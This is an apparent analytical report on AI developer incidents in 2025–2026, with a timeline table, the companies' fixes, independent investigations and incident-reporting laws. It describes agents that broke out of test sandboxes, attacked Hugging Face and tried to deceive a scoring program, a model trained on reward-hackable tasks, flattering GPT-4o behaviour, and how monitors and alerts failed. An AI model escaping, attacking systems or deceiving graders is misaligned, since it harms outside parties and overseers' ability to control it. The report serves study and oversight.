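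Anthropic also discovered a gap in the filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's risk report, notes that the company had not noticed the eleven-month gap earlier. A filter that is switched off looks the same as one that has found nothing to block, because neither raises an alert. Anthropic could have told them apart by regularly sending a forbidden test question through every route into the model and checking that the filter blocked it.

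### How long did each error last?

In the table, an earlier signal is one that somebody in the company had, or could have had, before the company recognised the error.

| Error | Began | Earlier signal | Who recognised it, and when | Correction | Main change to the routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | OpenAI, after users' complaints, by 27 April | Rollback from 28 April, about 24 hours | Behaviour can block a release |
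| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users' complaints from early August | Anthropic, after an investigation opened in late August | 4 to 18 September | Continuous tests of live systems |
| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Users' complaints | Anthropic, by 2 September | 2 September | Test for unexpected characters |
| Claude losing the most probable word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Related fault in December 2024 | Anthropic, by 4 September | 4 and 12 September, by model | More exact calculation |
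| Claude Code forgetting its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users' complaints | Anthropic, by 10 April | 10 April | More staff use the public version |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Records that nobody had reviewed | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Tests stopped on 23 July | Real-time monitoring of tests |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 12 May 2026 (message board); 11 July (attack) | Sighting in late May, alert on 27 June, crash on 4 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Tests stopped from 19 July, research model on 25 July | Pause unless an alert is shown to be false |
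| OpenAI's agents and a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Not known | OpenAI, in August | Reported to the government on 10 September | Not known |

Users noticed the flattery within days because they saw it in every conversation. The routing fault took about a month to correct because most people were unaffected at first. There were no users to report the breaches in Anthropic's tests or the access to the Medicare portal, and both went undiscovered for weeks or months. OpenAI told the government about the Medicare portal access 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after learning of it.

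In Anthropic's tests, nobody had looked at the evidence. With GPT-4o and the Hugging Face attack, people had seen warning signs, but the company went ahead anyway. More monitoring would help with the first problem, but it would not have helped much on 27 June, when the monitoring worked and the staff let the test continue.

The table contains only errors that somebody eventually found, so the delays it shows are probably shorter than they would be if it included undiscovered errors. It also makes companies that search for their errors and publish them look worse than companies that do neither, much as the better-led nursing units in Edmondson's study reported more mistakes.

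### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and restricted its research systems' access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring of the reasoning that its models write out before they act. Another model reads this reasoning for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round security. OpenAI had already used this monitoring elsewhere, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

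Under OpenAI's new rule, responders who get one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need proof of danger to act. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem, so agents could continue for about an hour even if everything works. That would have been fast enough in July, when three days passed between the new message board and the attack.

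The rule will be disruptive if the alerts are often wrong. Suppose OpenAI runs 100,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff would get ten false alarms a day, each of which could interrupt an experiment. They might start dismissing alerts without much investigation. This has already happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

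Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal security tests, and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. It built a monitor that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to tell the model clearly which systems it may attack. These three steps take little effort, and each addresses something that went wrong in 2026.

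### Is there evidence that the changes work?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. The claim also covers only the alert, not how staff would have responded to it.

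The company also repeated the security test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the safeguards for customers are useful, but not that it is safe to run a test that deliberately removes them.

Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software. It did find various misconfigurations that models had exploited, without harming any outside system. The search was worthwhile, but it can't show how many faults the monitor missed.

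There is better evidence that flawed training tasks were one of the causes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could be made to. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to break out and attack other systems more than the same model did before this training, and more than several public models did. Removing flawed tasks should therefore help. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for problems and repaired them before using them again. It thinks this prevented worse incidents, but that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the breaches.

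In a later assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. The company has since added tests for it, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Like OpenAI's new test for sycophancy, these tests can only detect a repeat of a known failure.

Planted errors would provide stronger evidence. OpenAI could stage an escape attempt every week without telling the people on call, then publish how often they stopped it and how long it took them. It is adding automated tests of its security controls, but people made the decision of 27 June, so the testing also needs to include people.

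### Can outsiders check the companies' accounts?

Nearly everything known about these errors comes from the companies that made them. The companies have reasons to be honest, since customers and competitors may contradict them, and both companies have published embarrassing details. But they also choose what to leave out. OpenAI, for example, published its report while it was still reviewing why its staff had responded as they did, so the staff's response is less well explained than the technical parts of the failure.

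The METR investigation is the main exception. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read messages and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They could not read everything themselves, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the researchers state where they believe this affected anything important.

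The investigators' assignment did not cover the earlier training incidents, how OpenAI investigated the attack, or whether its planned changes would work. They could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not explain why the staff missed the warnings. They also write that some of their decisions about wording were influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, which will always be a problem for investigators who need an invitation.

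METR has since argued that independent investigations should also look for root causes and judge whether the proposed remedies address them, according to The Decoder. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR.

Public authorities can investigate AI developers without their consent. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reports that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Investigators can obtain messages between employees that no company would publish voluntarily, but they usually start only after an incident becomes public.

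### When does a developer have to report an incident?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York set rules for reporting serious incidents that involve the most capable models.

| Law | In force | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Since 2 August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice specifies 2 to 15 days for the first report |
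| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A state office for AI developers | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident |

A company that has signed the EU code should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but the July 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties for those systems.

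It is less clear which of the incidents in the table these laws cover. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents did try to deceive the scoring program, and lawyers could argue about whether that meets the definition. The EU code names cyberattacks, but the AI Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack. The flattering GPT-4o and the faults in Claude would probably fall outside all three laws, although they affected far more people.

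The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic's models broke into a company in April, but a 15-day limit that runs from discovery would have started in late July, when Anthropic searched its records. A developer can therefore avoid having to report by never searching. The laws would improve detection more if they also required developers to keep complete records of their tests and review them within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. Anthropic's search took only two days, so this would be a reasonable burden.
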